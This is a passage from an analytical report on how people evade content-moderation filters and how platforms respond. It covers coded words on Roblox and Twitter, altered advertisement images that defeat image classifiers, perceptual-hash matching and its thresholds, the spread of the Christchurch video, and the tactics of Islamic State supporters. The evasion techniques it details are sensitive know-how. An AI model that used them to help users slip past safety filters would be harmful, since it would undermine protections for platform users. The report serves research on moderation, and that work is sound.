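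Lugo-Graulich's sample is also biased, because police had chosen many of the advertisements for investigation because they looked suspicious. Only 9% came from cases that turned out not to involve trafficking. With so few to compare against, and with emoji preserved for only some of the advertisements, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It is still better evidence than a correlation with suspect words. The Justice Research and Statistics Association's *A Guidebook for Law Enforcement and Prosecutors*, which grew out of the study, warns investigators that an escort advertisement alone cannot establish trafficking.

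### Sales, and posts that nobody found

Researchers can also learn little about sales from collected advertisements. Wang and colleagues found that illicit posts had received an average of 374 likes after 30 days, about ten times the figure they cite for an ordinary post. But likes do not measure sales, and some may have been fake, since one of the trades in their collection was selling fake popularity. Researchers cannot tell from an advertisement whether the seller has any drugs or only intends to take the buyer's money. Swindlers may even post more often than real sellers because they have no stock to run out of.

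The most successful disguises are the most likely to be missing from a collection of advertisements, because the search method limits what gets collected. Wang and colleagues' search loop moved from known hashtags and accounts to connected ones, so it would have missed a group of sellers who shared no hashtag or account with those already found. Their classifier read only text. The researchers noted that sellers who put contact details in images usually repeated them in their profiles, where the classifier could find them, but it might have missed a seller who put the whole offer in a picture.

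Posts that a filter blocked at once are also missing, so nobody can calculate the filter's miss rate from the collected posts. The researchers would have found the same 12.4 million illicit posts whether Twitter had blocked another 100 million before they appeared, for a miss rate of about 11%, or only one million, for a miss rate of about 93%.

### What users did after a block

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces forbidden parts of a chat message with hash marks, which everyone in the conversation sees immediately. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) uses these marks to study what people do after the filter masks a message. The research team recorded the chat window in four popular games and converted the recordings into text, which yielded 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked part or all of 88,273 messages,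 or about 4%.

The researchers then read 12,612 messages involving 94 users whom the filter had masked repeatedly. They sorted the users' responses into six types:

- splitting the blocked message across several lines, which was the most frequent
- rewording it, or changing its format by writing digits as words
- misspelling the blocked word
- replacing it with an abbreviation or other code word
- swapping letters for similar-looking digits or symbols
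- probing, which means trying several versions to see what the filter allows

When the filter masked the name of another chat service, one user tried an abbreviation, complained about the masking, and finally split the name across several lines. This is much better evidence of intent than a strange spelling in an advertisement, because the blocked attempt and the successful one appear in order. It also fits the prediction that people adapt quickly when a filter responds at once. However, the study had no similar group of users who received slower feedback, so it cannot show how much the speed mattered.

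Code words played a small part. Every example Kaushik and Hasan found was an insult or a swear word, and the surrounding messages made its meaning obvious. An advertiser needs a code that strangers already know, but two people in a conversation can work out a fragment or a misspelling as they go. A chatbot user is in a similar position to those two people. Most of the six tricks require no shared vocabulary.

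The 94 users were not typical, because the researchers chose people with at least seven masked messages, who were the most likely to show evasion. The study therefore doesn't measure how many users give up after one block. Children also misspell words for reasons other than evasion. The team used an AI model to search the full collection for unsafe conversations, but it missed more than a quarter of those in a test set, so the reported amount of harmful chat is a minimum.

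A few persistent users accounted for most of the masked messages, much as the 1,000 busiest accounts had produced a third of the illicit posts found on Twitter. Kaushik and Hasan infer that Roblox mostly judged messages one at a time and gave little weight to a user's record. They recommend reserving slower, more thorough checks for users the filter has already caught several times. That would make splitting a message across lines less useful, since the slower check could examine the lines together.

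### Whether codes last

There is much better evidence that sellers in different places use the same codes than that sellers in one place keep using the same codes for years.

Alfino and Roberts (2018), in *Code word usage in the online ivory trade*, searched eBay in four European Union countries for 19 code words and phrases. eBay had banned ivory, but sellers still offered it in all four countries and used codes consistently across them. Searching for "ivory" itself works badly because it is also the name of a colour. Roberts, quoted in the University of Kent's *Illegal ivory dealers starting to use similar code words*, argued that traders have to standardise their codes because they need to find buyers. A code that an operator learns in one country may therefore expose sellers in the others.

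Alfino and Roberts studied only eBay, so they could not say whether the same codes were in use on other sites. Wang and colleagues' work suggests that search terms, at least, often work on other platforms too. For each category, they took 20 terms that had led to illicit posts on Twitter and searched for them by hand on other platforms. They found at least one illicit post for 83% of the terms on Facebook, 52% on TikTok and 35% on YouTube. Many of these terms were probably plain words or place names, so the figures don't measure the spread of coded words alone.

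Evidence that codes last over time is weaker than some of the research implies. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,755 harmful videos and identified 13 coded terms, which appeared in at least 11.05% of them. They call the terms "stable", but their evidence is a single annotated collection, without counts from different dates. The collection was not a random sample, because the team had used recurring keywords to find more videos of the same kind. At least one of the 13 terms is the ordinary name of a harmful product, so it is a poor example of a code.

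The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has published a guide to drug emoji for parents and teachers since at least 2021, which allows a rough comparison across years. *Emoji Drug Code* (2021) groups emoji under ten drugs or pairs of drugs and four "dealer signals", such as one for a large batch. The 2026 version keeps all of these headings, and the main change in wording is from "fake" to "counterfeit" prescription drugs.

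This is better evidence about the guide than about the dealers, because the headings would be the same even if dealers had replaced every emoji beneath them. An agency might also keep an emoji in a leaflet after most dealers have stopped using it, because some still do. Both versions carry a warning that their examples come from DEA investigations and are not a complete list, so a new code could circulate for some time before it appeared there.

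A proper test would count each code monthly in posts collected the same way throughout, and record when the filter changed. Wang and colleagues' dated posts could support such a count for about six months, but their 31% figure pools the whole period. A falling count alone would not show whether sellers had dropped the code or the filter had started removing it. If the count stayed level for years, the code would presumably no longer be secret, especially if it appeared in the government's leaflet for parents. Sellers might still use it because buyers know to search for it and the filter fails to block it.

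## Altered images and video in illicit promotion

A seller who puts the whole offer in a picture avoids every text-only filter. The operator then needs an image filter, and sellers respond by altering the images.

### Four million images from two Chinese sites

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues studied pornographic images that carry advertisements, mostly for pornographic videos, websites and apps. Between March and August 2018, they collected 4,042,698 images from busy forums on Baidu Tieba and from comments under popular accounts on Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. Both sites ban explicit images.

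To find the altered ones, the researchers built a detector around two things a seller cannot hide completely. Buyers need a way to make contact, and they need to see enough of the picture to be interested. The detector works in four steps:

1. Look for text or a QR code (a square barcode that phones can read), and drop any image that has neither.
2. Find each person in the image and separate the figure from the background.
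3. Run a classifier on each figure, and keep the image if any one of them looks explicit.
4. Submit the image to four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and keep it only if at least one of them misses it.

Because of the third step, altering most of a picture does not help a seller who leaves one figure fairly clear.

The researchers tested the detector on 500 images that they had labelled by hand, half of them altered advertisements. It flagged 233 images, 212 of them correctly, for a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 91%. Its recall (the share of altered advertisements it flagged) was 85%. It missed 38 advertisements, 26 of them because its first step failed to find the text. The false alarms included athletes, comic books, and photographs of hands and feet.

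A detector's precision on ordinary traffic is hard to estimate from a test set that is half advertisements. The detector wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 harmless images, a false positive rate of 8.4%. At that rate it would have raised about 340,000 false alarms on the full collection, yet Yuan and colleagues report only 4,353 altered advertisements. Either the harmless test images were unusually difficult, or people removed most of the false alarms afterwards, which may be why the paper calls its finds "confirmed".

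Of the 4,353 images, 35.6% passed all four existing detectors. Each detector alone caught roughly 28% to 40%. These figures are not general pass rates, because the fourth step had removed every image that all four detectors caught. If that step removed another 4,353 images, the share passing all four would be about 18%. The sample also excludes images that the sites blocked at upload. It is biased in the other direction too, because it excludes images altered so heavily that the researchers' own detector missed them.

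### Why crude changes are enough

The sellers' alterations were easy to see.

| Type of change | Share of the 4,353 images |
|---|---|
| Adding noise, such as random specks | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the image | 34.8% |
| Rotating it | 24.9% |
| Blurring it | 19.0% |
| Changing its colours | 3.7% |
| Overlaying a texture | 3.0% |
| Making it partly transparent | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many images combined several changes, and 816 of them combined at least three.

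Academic research on fooling image classifiers has concentrated on a much subtler method, which uses the classifier's own mathematics to calculate tiny changes that make it misread an image while a person sees nothing unusual. Yuan and colleagues looked for such images in their collection and found none. To check that their detector could have caught them, they made 200 of their own, all of which got past Yahoo's model. The detector caught 196.

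Sellers have little reason to make their alterations hard to notice, because customers do not mind a grainy or tilted picture as long as it is recognisable and appealing. This is good evidence for the prediction that evaders use the easiest trick that works.

Crude changes work because these classifiers depend partly on edges and skin colour. Yahoo had published its model, so the researchers could examine its first layer, which detects edges, and they found that the alterations degraded the features it extracted. They also applied five of the changes, at four strengths each, to 250 unaltered explicit images, and with suitable settings all five made Google's and Yahoo's detectors less effective. The researchers suspect that the training sets contained too few rotated pictures. Operators can add altered copies to their training data fairly easily, but this prepares a classifier only for the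 alterations they thought to include.

Altered images seem to be rarer where the rules are looser. In a small test on Twitter, Yuan and colleagues found six altered images among 80,000, about one-fourteenth of the rate on the Chinese sites. They attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China, which fits the prediction that people disguise things only where they have to. Six images are too few to estimate the Twitter rate precisely.

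### Contacts, reused pictures and hijacked accounts

Sellers also disguised their contact details. Of 1,430 QR codes in the advertisements, 595 were unreadable to a common open-source scanner but readable to the one in WeChat, the messaging app many of the buyers used. Sellers could distort a code as long as WeChat on the customer's phone could still read it.

They also reused material heavily. One QR code appeared in 669 different images, and 3,981 of the 4,353 images shared explicit content with at least one other image. The largest campaign used 1,314 accounts to spread 1,325 images, and 1,238 of those were altered versions of the same picture. An operator who linked images by their contents could have uncovered much of that campaign from a single example. On Twitter, by contrast, shared contacts had exposed few groups of accounts.

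By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 89% of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted these advertisements, while only 15% of the 472 Weibo accounts were gone. The researchers had stopped collecting from Tieba six weeks earlier and from Weibo only five days earlier, so Baidu had had much more time to act, and the difference does not show that it was stricter.

Yuan and colleagues judged that criminals had hijacked 166 of the 332 surviving Tieba accounts and 211 of the surviving Weibo accounts from ordinary users. A seller loses little when a platform operator bans a hijacked account, but the real owner may lose years of posts.

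### How perceptual hashing works

According to *It's Not What It Looks Like* (Hao, Luo and colleagues, 2021), perceptual hashing software first transforms an image, for example by smoothing it. It then extracts features that ordinary edits should not change much and converts them into a string of ones and zeros. To compare two images, the software divides the number of positions at which their strings differ by the string length. If the result, called the distance, is below a threshold, it treats the images as a match.

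The table shows invented 16-bit fingerprints. Real ones are longer, often 64 bits or more.

| Image | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the original | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1011 0010 0110 1001 | 0 | 0 |
| Resized copy | 1011 0110 0110 1001 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Heavily altered copy | 1001 0111 0010 1101 | 5 | 0.31 |
| Unrelated picture | 0110 0011 1100 1010 | 8 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the software matches only the resized copy. At 0.4, it also matches the heavily altered one but still rejects the unrelated picture. Hao and colleagues found that researchers mostly use thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4.

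The higher setting would be unusable with a large library, although it looks better in this example. Suppose each bit of an unrelated picture's 64-bit fingerprint has an even chance of matching the original. At a threshold of 0.1, which allows six bits to differ, a library of 2.4 million fingerprints would produce about one chance match per 92,000 uploads. Allowing 12 bits to differ would produce about one for every two uploads. Allowing 20 bits, which is enough to catch the heavily altered copy, would produce more than 4,000 per upload. Longer fingerprints reduce the problem, but real pictures resemble each other more than random strings do.

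Even a low threshold is enough to catch mass reposting. One advertisement in Yuan and colleagues' collection appeared 4,171 times on Tieba, posted by 251 users, and a single fingerprint would have caught every unaltered copy. The Internet Watch Foundation's *All-time hash data* describes the same use of fingerprints against images of child sexual abuse. The foundation, a non-profit that works to remove such images, gives companies a list of fingerprints so they can block known images quickly without anyone having to view them again.

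Matching misses new material, so the list has to keep growing. The Internet Watch Foundation added 317,101 new images and videos to it in 2025. A determined evader can also alter a known image so that its fingerprint no longer matches. Hao and colleagues showed this by making images that looked much like the originals but that reverse image search engines often failed to link to them.

### The Christchurch video

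On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. According to the company's figures in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the broadcast drew fewer than 200 views while it was live, and no one reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Before Facebook learned of the video, a user of the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on another site.

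In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload, roughly 80% of those it found, and removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared. The true share blocked at upload was probably lower, because these figures leave out any copies Facebook had not found by then. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that the company later put its removals at 4.5 million, but that total covers all content related to the attack.

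Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Rosen blamed some of them on a core group who kept editing and re-uploading the video to defeat detection. Many other people unintentionally made it harder to match by filming a television or computer screen with a phone, recording their own screens, or cutting the footage into new formats for websites. Some of them wanted to condemn the attack. A filter that checks only the file cannot distinguish between these uploaders, and Facebook chose to ban even short excerpts in news reports.

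Each version had nearly 1,900 known copies on average. Once Facebook had the fingerprint of a version, it could block the other copies automatically, but it had to find the first copy of each in some other way. One way was to match the soundtrack. People often left it alone, like the contact details in an advertisement, even when they had changed the picture too much to match.

A classifier might have caught the original broadcast, but Facebook's did not. Rosen explained that such attacks are too rare to provide thousands of training examples, and that live-streamed video games can look similar. If the system flagged thousands of games, reviewers might miss a real attack among them.

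### A shared library of fingerprints

Companies share fingerprints of blocked videos through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four of them founded in 2017, to make the videos harder to repost on other sites. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook shared fingerprints of the 800 versions of the video through GIFCT's database (Facebook, *Update on New Zealand*, 2019). Members exchange fingerprints rather than the files, and each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match.

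GIFCT (2025) counted 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in the database at the end of 2024. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) gives about 2.4 million fingerprints, of which members added about 123,500 during 2025. The second total is about six times the first because it counts fingerprints rather than items, and one item can presumably have several. Neither figure shows how many uploads the database has helped to block.

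Sharing fingerprints helps only the sites that take part. Seven companies, including TikTok and Roblox, joined in 2025, bringing the total to 39, but X left to focus on its own safety work. A shared library can also spread mistakes, because a fingerprint one company adds wrongly becomes available to all the others. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes an examination of the rules for inclusion, which led to recommendations on accuracy and transparency that GIFCT planned to adopt during 2025.

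Anthropic was another of the new members. A chatbot company can use fingerprints to recognise known propaganda that a user uploads. Fingerprints are much less useful for checking what the model writes, because it can word the same forbidden answer differently each time.

### Pictures unlike the training data

Image classifiers also miss undisguised pictures. Guo, Utkarsh and colleagues (2024), in *Moderating Illicit Online Image Promotion for Unsafe User-Generated Content Games*, collected images posted on X to promote games made by Roblox users. The abstract describes all 2,924 images as sexually explicit or violent, but the researchers labeled 1,101 of them "safe". In a sample of 500, 97.8% were plain screenshots.

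The researchers tested five widely used detectors on 1,000 of the explicit game images. Four caught between 13% and 17%, and Google's caught 67%. The same five caught between 81% and 99% of explicit photographs and anime drawings. The game characters, built from simple shapes, apparently looked too different from the detectors' training images. A high miss rate is therefore weak evidence of deliberate evasion.

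Guo and colleagues got much better results from a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that takes both pictures and text. The model was right 60% of the time when they asked it one broad question about whether an image was unsafe, and 94% of the time when they told it that the image came from a game and asked a series of narrower questions.

A conventional classifier retrained on the game images reached 90%, close to the vision-language model's result. But when the researchers removed the explicit parts from 20 images, the retrained classifier still flagged all 20, while the vision-language model correctly cleared 18. The classifier seems to have learned what these promotions usually look like, so it might also flag innocent games in the same style.

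AI-generated images cause a similar problem. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared eight classifiers on about 10,000 real-world and AI-generated images, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. On sexual images, one classifier scored 0.833 for real-world images but 0.727 for AI-generated ones. Two others trained on real-world images also did worse on AI-generated ones. A classifier trained only on AI-generated images did better on them, scoring 0.815 compared with 0.692 for real-world images.

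AI-generated images are therefore harder for only some classifiers. The older ones struggled partly because of painted styles and grids of small pictures. When the researchers gave real images these features, the classifiers made more mistakes, though this test used only 17 originals. A vision-language model that the researchers trained on their own collection did better, scoring 0.790 on AI-generated images, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model and the best of the commercial systems they tested. Some of the test images came from the same collection as the training data, so the advantage may be smaller on pictures from newer image generators.

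Image generators can also produce scenes that look harmless up close but show a hateful word or symbol from a distance, which would be laborious to make by hand. For *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) produced 1,571 of these images and tested six classifiers on them. The best caught 24.5% of the hidden symbols, compared with 84.6% of the same symbols shown plainly. The other five caught fewer than half of the plain symbols, so their failures on the hidden ones are weak evidence that the disguise works. The best of nine vision-language models caught about 10% of the hidden symbols or words.

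The three researchers who labelled the images also missed the message at first in 540 of them, about a third, even though they knew which messages to look for. Many viewers would likewise miss the message if a propagandist used the subtlest versions. Detection improved considerably when the researchers blurred the images and increased the contrast before running the classifier, which has much the same effect as stepping back from the picture.

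## What happened after platforms tightened or relaxed their rules

To tell whether a filter caused people to disguise their posts, researchers need to observe the same community before and after a platform changes its rules or enforcement, because counting disguised posts cannot show the cause. Ideally, they would also observe a second community that the change did not affect. Few studies have done both.

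### Instagram's blocked tags

In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some popular hashtags used by people who promote anorexia and bulimia as acceptable ways to live. It labeled other hashtags with warnings and links to sources of help. Like illicit sellers, these users wanted to find one another while hiding from outsiders, in this case friends and family.

Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* summarises a 2016 study by Stevie Chancellor, Munmun De Choudhury and colleagues, who examined 2.5 million pro-eating-disorder posts from 2011 to 2014. People could still post the 17 tags that Instagram moderated, but they largely switched to near-identical misspellings. Each moderated tag had an average of 40 variants, and one had 107. Posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. These posts also mentioned self-harm,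 isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts by the wider community of people with eating disorders.

Georgia Tech's headline also says the ban "makes it worse", but these figures do not prove that. The people who learned the new spellings may already have been the most committed members. Suppose that before the ban, casual members wrote 70 posts that got 20 likes each, and committed members wrote 30 posts that got 30 likes each. If the casual members then leave and nothing else changes, the average rises by 30%, from 23 likes per post to 30, while the total falls from 2,300 likes to 900.

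Instagram was also growing quickly in those years, so the posts with misspelled tags, which were mostly later, had a larger potential audience. De Choudhury suggested that the ban was responsible because a search now turned up dozens of similar tags, which gave people more to look at. Testing this would require a comparison with communities whose tags Instagram had not restricted.

The study is much stronger evidence that the community adapted. Blocking 17 tags left Instagram with roughly 680 to track. Even a complete list would have missed part of the community. *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) found that such material also circulated without tags, that users had devised other signals to recognise each other, and that the platforms' own recommendation systems kept spreading it.

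### Child abuse material after a warning to the platforms

In June 2023 Stanford Internet Observatory's *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* described large networks of accounts, apparently run by minors, that openly advertised sexual abuse material the minors had made of themselves. The researchers briefed the companies involved, then carried out a smaller follow-up study, *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem*. It reports that Instagram and Twitter had restricted many of the networks' hashtags. Instagram had also fully blocked searches that had previously triggered only a warning users could click past. Yet the researchers found "minimal change to seller strategy".

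Sellers mainly changed what the platforms had blocked. Some made a small addition to a blocked tag, which was enough because the filter apparently looked for an exact match. They also became more likely to claim to be adults in one part of a profile and contradict that claim in another. Sellers kept using older, simpler ways of disguising an age because these still worked. This fits the prediction that evaders use the easiest trick that works.

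The researchers recommended blocking any tag that contains a banned string of characters. This would catch tags that add characters to a banned string, but not misspellings, and it would need some care because innocent words can contain the same string. Single-emoji tags are harder to police because most people use the emoji innocently. For those, the researchers suggested flagging emoji that become prominent in the networks for thorough review.

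The researchers concluded that neither platform seemed able to track changes in the networks' codes, and that human investigators were best placed to notice them. On Twitter, some of the people who noticed were buyers and sellers of legal adult content, who publicly asked others to report accounts that used their hashtags to sell abuse material. The researchers found nothing similar on Instagram, where adult content is banned and its sellers have reason to avoid attention.

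The follow-up found fewer likely sellers than the original study, with 162 on Instagram and 81 on Twitter, but the networks may not have shrunk. The researchers gathered most of the new data in a week, whereas the original data took months to gather. They had also lost the data access they once used to search Twitter systematically, and they could not tell how many of the accounts belonged to the original networks.

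### Forums that Reddit closed

A better-designed study, *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026), had a more encouraging result. It examined Reddit's ban of about 2,000 forums for hateful content on 29 June 2020, which left their users' accounts open. Using 2.1 billion comments from that year, the study compared about 189,000 people who had commented in the larger banned forums with other Reddit users.

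The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among unaffected users from the change among affected ones. For example, if affected users went from 50 slurs per 10,000 comments to 36 while everyone else went from 20 to 16, the affected users' rate fell by 14, but 4 of that might have happened without the ban. The estimated effect of the ban is then a fall of 10, or 20% of the original rate.

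Those numbers are invented, but the real estimate was also about 20%. The estimate covers only comments outside the banned forums, so the removal of the worst forums does not by itself explain it. Affected users also became less hateful relative to other people in the same discussions, so they had not just moved to more polite forums. The most active users of the banned forums commented about 10% more on the rest of Reddit, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had rebuilt the forums elsewhere on the site.

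For this report, the study's main weakness is that it counted slurs, so someone who switched to a coded insult would look like someone who had stopped insulting people. Di Lizia and Shevchenko are still studying wider changes in language. Slurs also fell no further among people who had spent most of their time in the banned forums than among occasional visitors, which is slightly puzzling. The researchers infer that whether someone had visited the forums at all matters more than how often.

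Reddit's ban may have worked better than Instagram's because a forum is harder to replace than a tag. Anyone can invent a new spelling of a banned tag in seconds, and others can find it by searching for something close to the old one. A new forum needs members and moderators, and once it is big enough to be useful, it is big enough for the platform to notice. Sellers face a similar problem when the authorities close a whole market.

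### Islamic State supporters, 2014 to 2026

The longest record of adaptation comes from online supporters of Islamic State, the jihadist group that declared a caliphate in Iraq and Syria in 2014. At first they hid so little that anyone who knew what to look for could recognise them on Twitter by their names and profile pictures, and Twitter's suggestions of accounts to follow led from one supporter's account to the next. A study of 20,000 of these accounts between September 2014 and January 2015 found that Twitter had suspended only 3.4%.

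Twitter began sustained removal of pro-Islamic State accounts in 2016. Conway and Lakhani report in *Islamic State's Twitter network is decimated* that Twitter said it suspended an average of 40,000 a month between mid-February and mid-July. For *Disrupting Daesh* (2018), they and four colleagues tracked 722 such accounts in early 2017 and saw Twitter suspend 63% of them. The median account had 14 followers, compared with 177 in 2014. By April, most of the accounts had default or innocuous profile pictures, and many had random strings of letters and numbers for names.

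This largely destroyed the community on Twitter, because supporters could no longer recognise each other, and most moved to the messaging service Telegram. It was less effective against people who only wanted to distribute links. On 3 April 2017 the researchers identified 153 accounts spreading that day's official propaganda, 50 of them apparently created that evening for the purpose. By the end of the next day 76% of those 50 were gone, but supporters had already opened a similar number to distribute the next batch.

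Three years later, supporters on Facebook were using more elaborate methods. Ayad (2020), in *The Propaganda Pipeline*, followed 288 accounts for 87 days and recorded six tactics:

- hijacking other people's accounts
- masking videos, for example by blurring the group's symbols or adding a news channel's logo
- putting links to propaganda in comments
- organising "raids" to flood other pages with comments
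- attaching popular hashtags to propaganda
- breaking up text or using unusual fonts

One person controlled 90 of the accounts, some of which posted nothing and served as spares. Facebook told Ayad that its normal procedures had removed 250 of the 288 and that 30 had remained live undetected. The disguises therefore protected only a minority of the accounts, and the network survived largely by replacing the ones it lost.

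*Exploit and Evade to Remain and Expand* (Ayad, 2023) reports that supporters were still using all six tactics and had added others. They set up supposedly independent news outlets, scribbled over logos, placed videos inside a picture of a television, and played official speeches over harmless footage. Some of the outlets gave followers the key to a code of 42 emoji that stood for words a text filter might catch, such as "killing" and "ambush". A moderator who joined the audience could get the key too. Ayad also found 168 Facebook pages that openly used the name of the group's defunct radio station, so some supporters had already found they did not need a disguise.

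By 2026 many more seemed to have reached the same conclusion. *Forgetting the basics?* (McCafferty, 2026) identified 158 prolific pro-Islamic State accounts on Facebook in January. They had 375,788 followers in total, though some people may have been counted more than once. Forty-eight of the accounts had profile pictures showing symbols of support, such as the group's flag or seal. The accounts posted official videos and newsletters under their original titles and made little effort to get around filters. Some of the propaganda was years old and should already have been in the shared hash database. All 158 accounts were still active in March.

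| Period and platform | Accounts studied | Share removed | Typical disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014–January 2015, Twitter | 20,000 | 3.4% | Little |
| February–April 2017, Twitter | 722 | 63% | Blank pictures, random names |
| April–July 2020, Facebook | 288 | 87%, by Facebook's count | Hijacked accounts, masked videos, broken-up text |
| January–March 2026, Facebook | 158 | None | Little |

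The researchers found the accounts in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the lack of removals in 2026 is hard to attribute to chance. If each of the 158 accounts had independently faced even a 2% risk of suspension over those weeks, the chance of no suspensions would have been about 4%.

### Did enforcement drive the disguise?

Disguise was most common when platforms removed the most accounts, which fits the prediction that evasion fades when enforcement does. But the same pattern could appear even if supporters never changed their behaviour. Suppose they always open 80 undisguised accounts for every 20 disguised ones. If a strict platform removes 95% of the undisguised accounts and 20% of the disguised ones, 4 undisguised and 16 disguised accounts remain, so a researcher will find that 80% are disguised. If the platform stops removing accounts, that share will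 be 20%.

Some of the adaptation was certainly real. Supporters who stayed on Twitter toned down their posts or locked their accounts after repeated suspensions, and someone wrote a key to the emoji code. The evidence that supporters later gave up disguise is weaker, because nobody followed the same people from 2020 to 2026 and because accounts that display a flag are easier for researchers to find than accounts that hide one.

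Some supporters were also still using disguise in 2026. Ayad (2026), in *Coordinating Through Chaos*, studied 350 Facebook accounts around the same time as McCafferty and called the supporters' tactics "unchanged". Some accounts blurred the group's logo while others left it in plain view, and supporters' news outlets were distributing a code that now had 47 emoji. This is consistent with a slow return to openness. It also shows that the method of handing out a key had lasted more than two years, though the individual codes may not have.

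Differences between languages are stronger evidence, because they occur on one platform at one time. Ayad found that Bengali-language accounts on Facebook seemed to face less moderation than others, and that they drew the most engagement with unaltered Islamic State videos. On TikTok, Kurdish-language accounts appeared to have survived because moderators paid less attention to Kurdish than to Arabic or English. Supporters who write in a poorly moderated language have less need for coded terms.

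Sources disagree on how far enforcement had weakened overall. McCafferty blames a retreat by the big American companies, which changed their policies and lost experienced staff. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026) describes the rules on terrorism as unchanged but less well enforced. But Ristuccia writes in *No shadowbans. No algorithmic games* (2026) that major platforms have intensified moderation in recent years under pressure from regulators. Both accounts could be true if companies put more effort into some problems or languages than others. Ayad measured a rise in engagement with Islamic State influencers but said it was unclear whether gaps in moderation caused it.

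Another count suggests that looser enforcement let more abuse through. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* compares abusive comments aimed at American lawmakers before and after Meta cut back its own searches for violations. Threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, and targeted expressions of hate from 6,900 to more than 30,000. Part of the rise may be comments that Meta would previously have deleted before they could be counted. Some people may also have stopped misspelling their insults, which would make the same amount of abuse easier to find. Political events could have contributed as well.

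For any filter, including one on a chatbot, a fall in disguised attempts may likewise mean either that people have given up or that undisguised attempts now get through.

Strict enforcement on one platform also affects others. According to the Social Science Research Council, Tamar Mitts draws on data about more than a hundred militant and hate organisations in *Safe Havens for Hate* to argue that uneven rules across platforms create havens where such groups can organise and recruit before campaigning elsewhere. The move from Twitter to Telegram fits this account. Telegram reached fewer people, but Conway and Lakhani worried that those who followed the group there were more committed.

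### People who disguise permitted speech

Many people who use coded language are not breaking any rule. Social media users, especially on TikTok, use misspellings, symbols and substitute words, popularly called "algospeak", to avoid automated moderation. In *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed users who did this when posting about harmless subjects they believed the platform did not want. Algospeak helped them avoid penalties but often made it harder to produce good videos.

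People who use algospeak seldom know exactly what a platform's filter blocks. They learn by trial and error or copy what others do, and some disguise words that the filter would have allowed. Algospeak is therefore a poor guide to a platform's rules, and it may persist after the platform has relaxed them.

News organisations also disguise words to avoid moderation. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says its TikTok videos about drug policy or extremism are sometimes flagged "almost immediately". Her team replaces letters with numbers, symbols and asterisks. It avoids substitute words because they often make sense only in one language or group, and Deutsche Welle publishes in 32 languages. With so wide an audience, it can't disguise words much before some people stop understanding them.

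Avoiding filters burdens some users more than others. The linguist Kendra Calhoun, interviewed by the University of Illinois, calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship" and says that TikTok's moderation disproportionately affects people who are already marginalised. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% for Facebook, but an average like this does not show whose posts Meta wrongly removed.

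Groups that try to make drug use less dangerous are especially vulnerable to tighter rules, because they have to name the same substances as dealers. TalkingDrugs' *Algospeak and the Harm Reduction Consequences of Content Moderation* describes YouTube channels on drug safety that lost views and advertising income after the company changed its algorithms. YouTube made the changes because advertisers objected to appearing beside extremist videos. It also deleted some drug-safety channels. TalkingDrugs campaigns on drug policy and doesn't say how many channels were affected, so the scale of the damage is uncertain. Viewers could be seriously harmed, since someone who can't find a warning about a dangerous drug combination may take it anyway.

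Algospeak also makes filters less accurate. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts about drugs come from dealers, and that 30 of those contain a coded word. If 1% of the other 9,900 posts also contain one, dealers wrote about 23% of the coded posts. If wrongly blocked users start using coded words too, and that 1% rises to 10%, the dealers' share drops to about 3%. An operator who blocks too many innocent posts therefore leads honest users to adopt coded words, which makes those words much weaker evidence that a dealer wrote the post.

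## Market shutdowns, payment blocks and changes in law

Police, payment companies and legislators have also targeted things that a seller needs and cannot recover by rewording an advertisement, such as a bank account, a website or a marketplace. These measures were not experiments, but most had a clear starting date, so researchers could compare the trade before and after.

### The banks behind junk email

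For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues gathered nearly a billion web addresses from junk email over three months in 2010. They followed the addresses to shops selling medicines, counterfeit software and fake luxury goods, then bought from the shops to see which banks took the money. This let them compare the points where someone could interrupt the trade.

| What the shop needs | How concentrated the supply was | Cost of a replacement |
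|---|---|---|
| Web address | One registrar had sold almost 40% of them | Often under $1 |
| Web hosting | One company hosted about 10% of the sites | From about $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the goods | Days or weeks of checks, plus withheld revenue |

The withheld revenue matters most. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of each merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. With a six-month hold, a shop that takes in $1 million a month always has about $600,000 withheld, and may lose all of it if the bank closes the account.

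The idea was soon tested. In late 2011 brand owners began making test purchases from these shops and complaining to the card networks, which traced the bank that handled the payment and threatened it with fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) combines records of about 170 complaints with 676 orders that the researchers attempted over two years from 40 sales networks.

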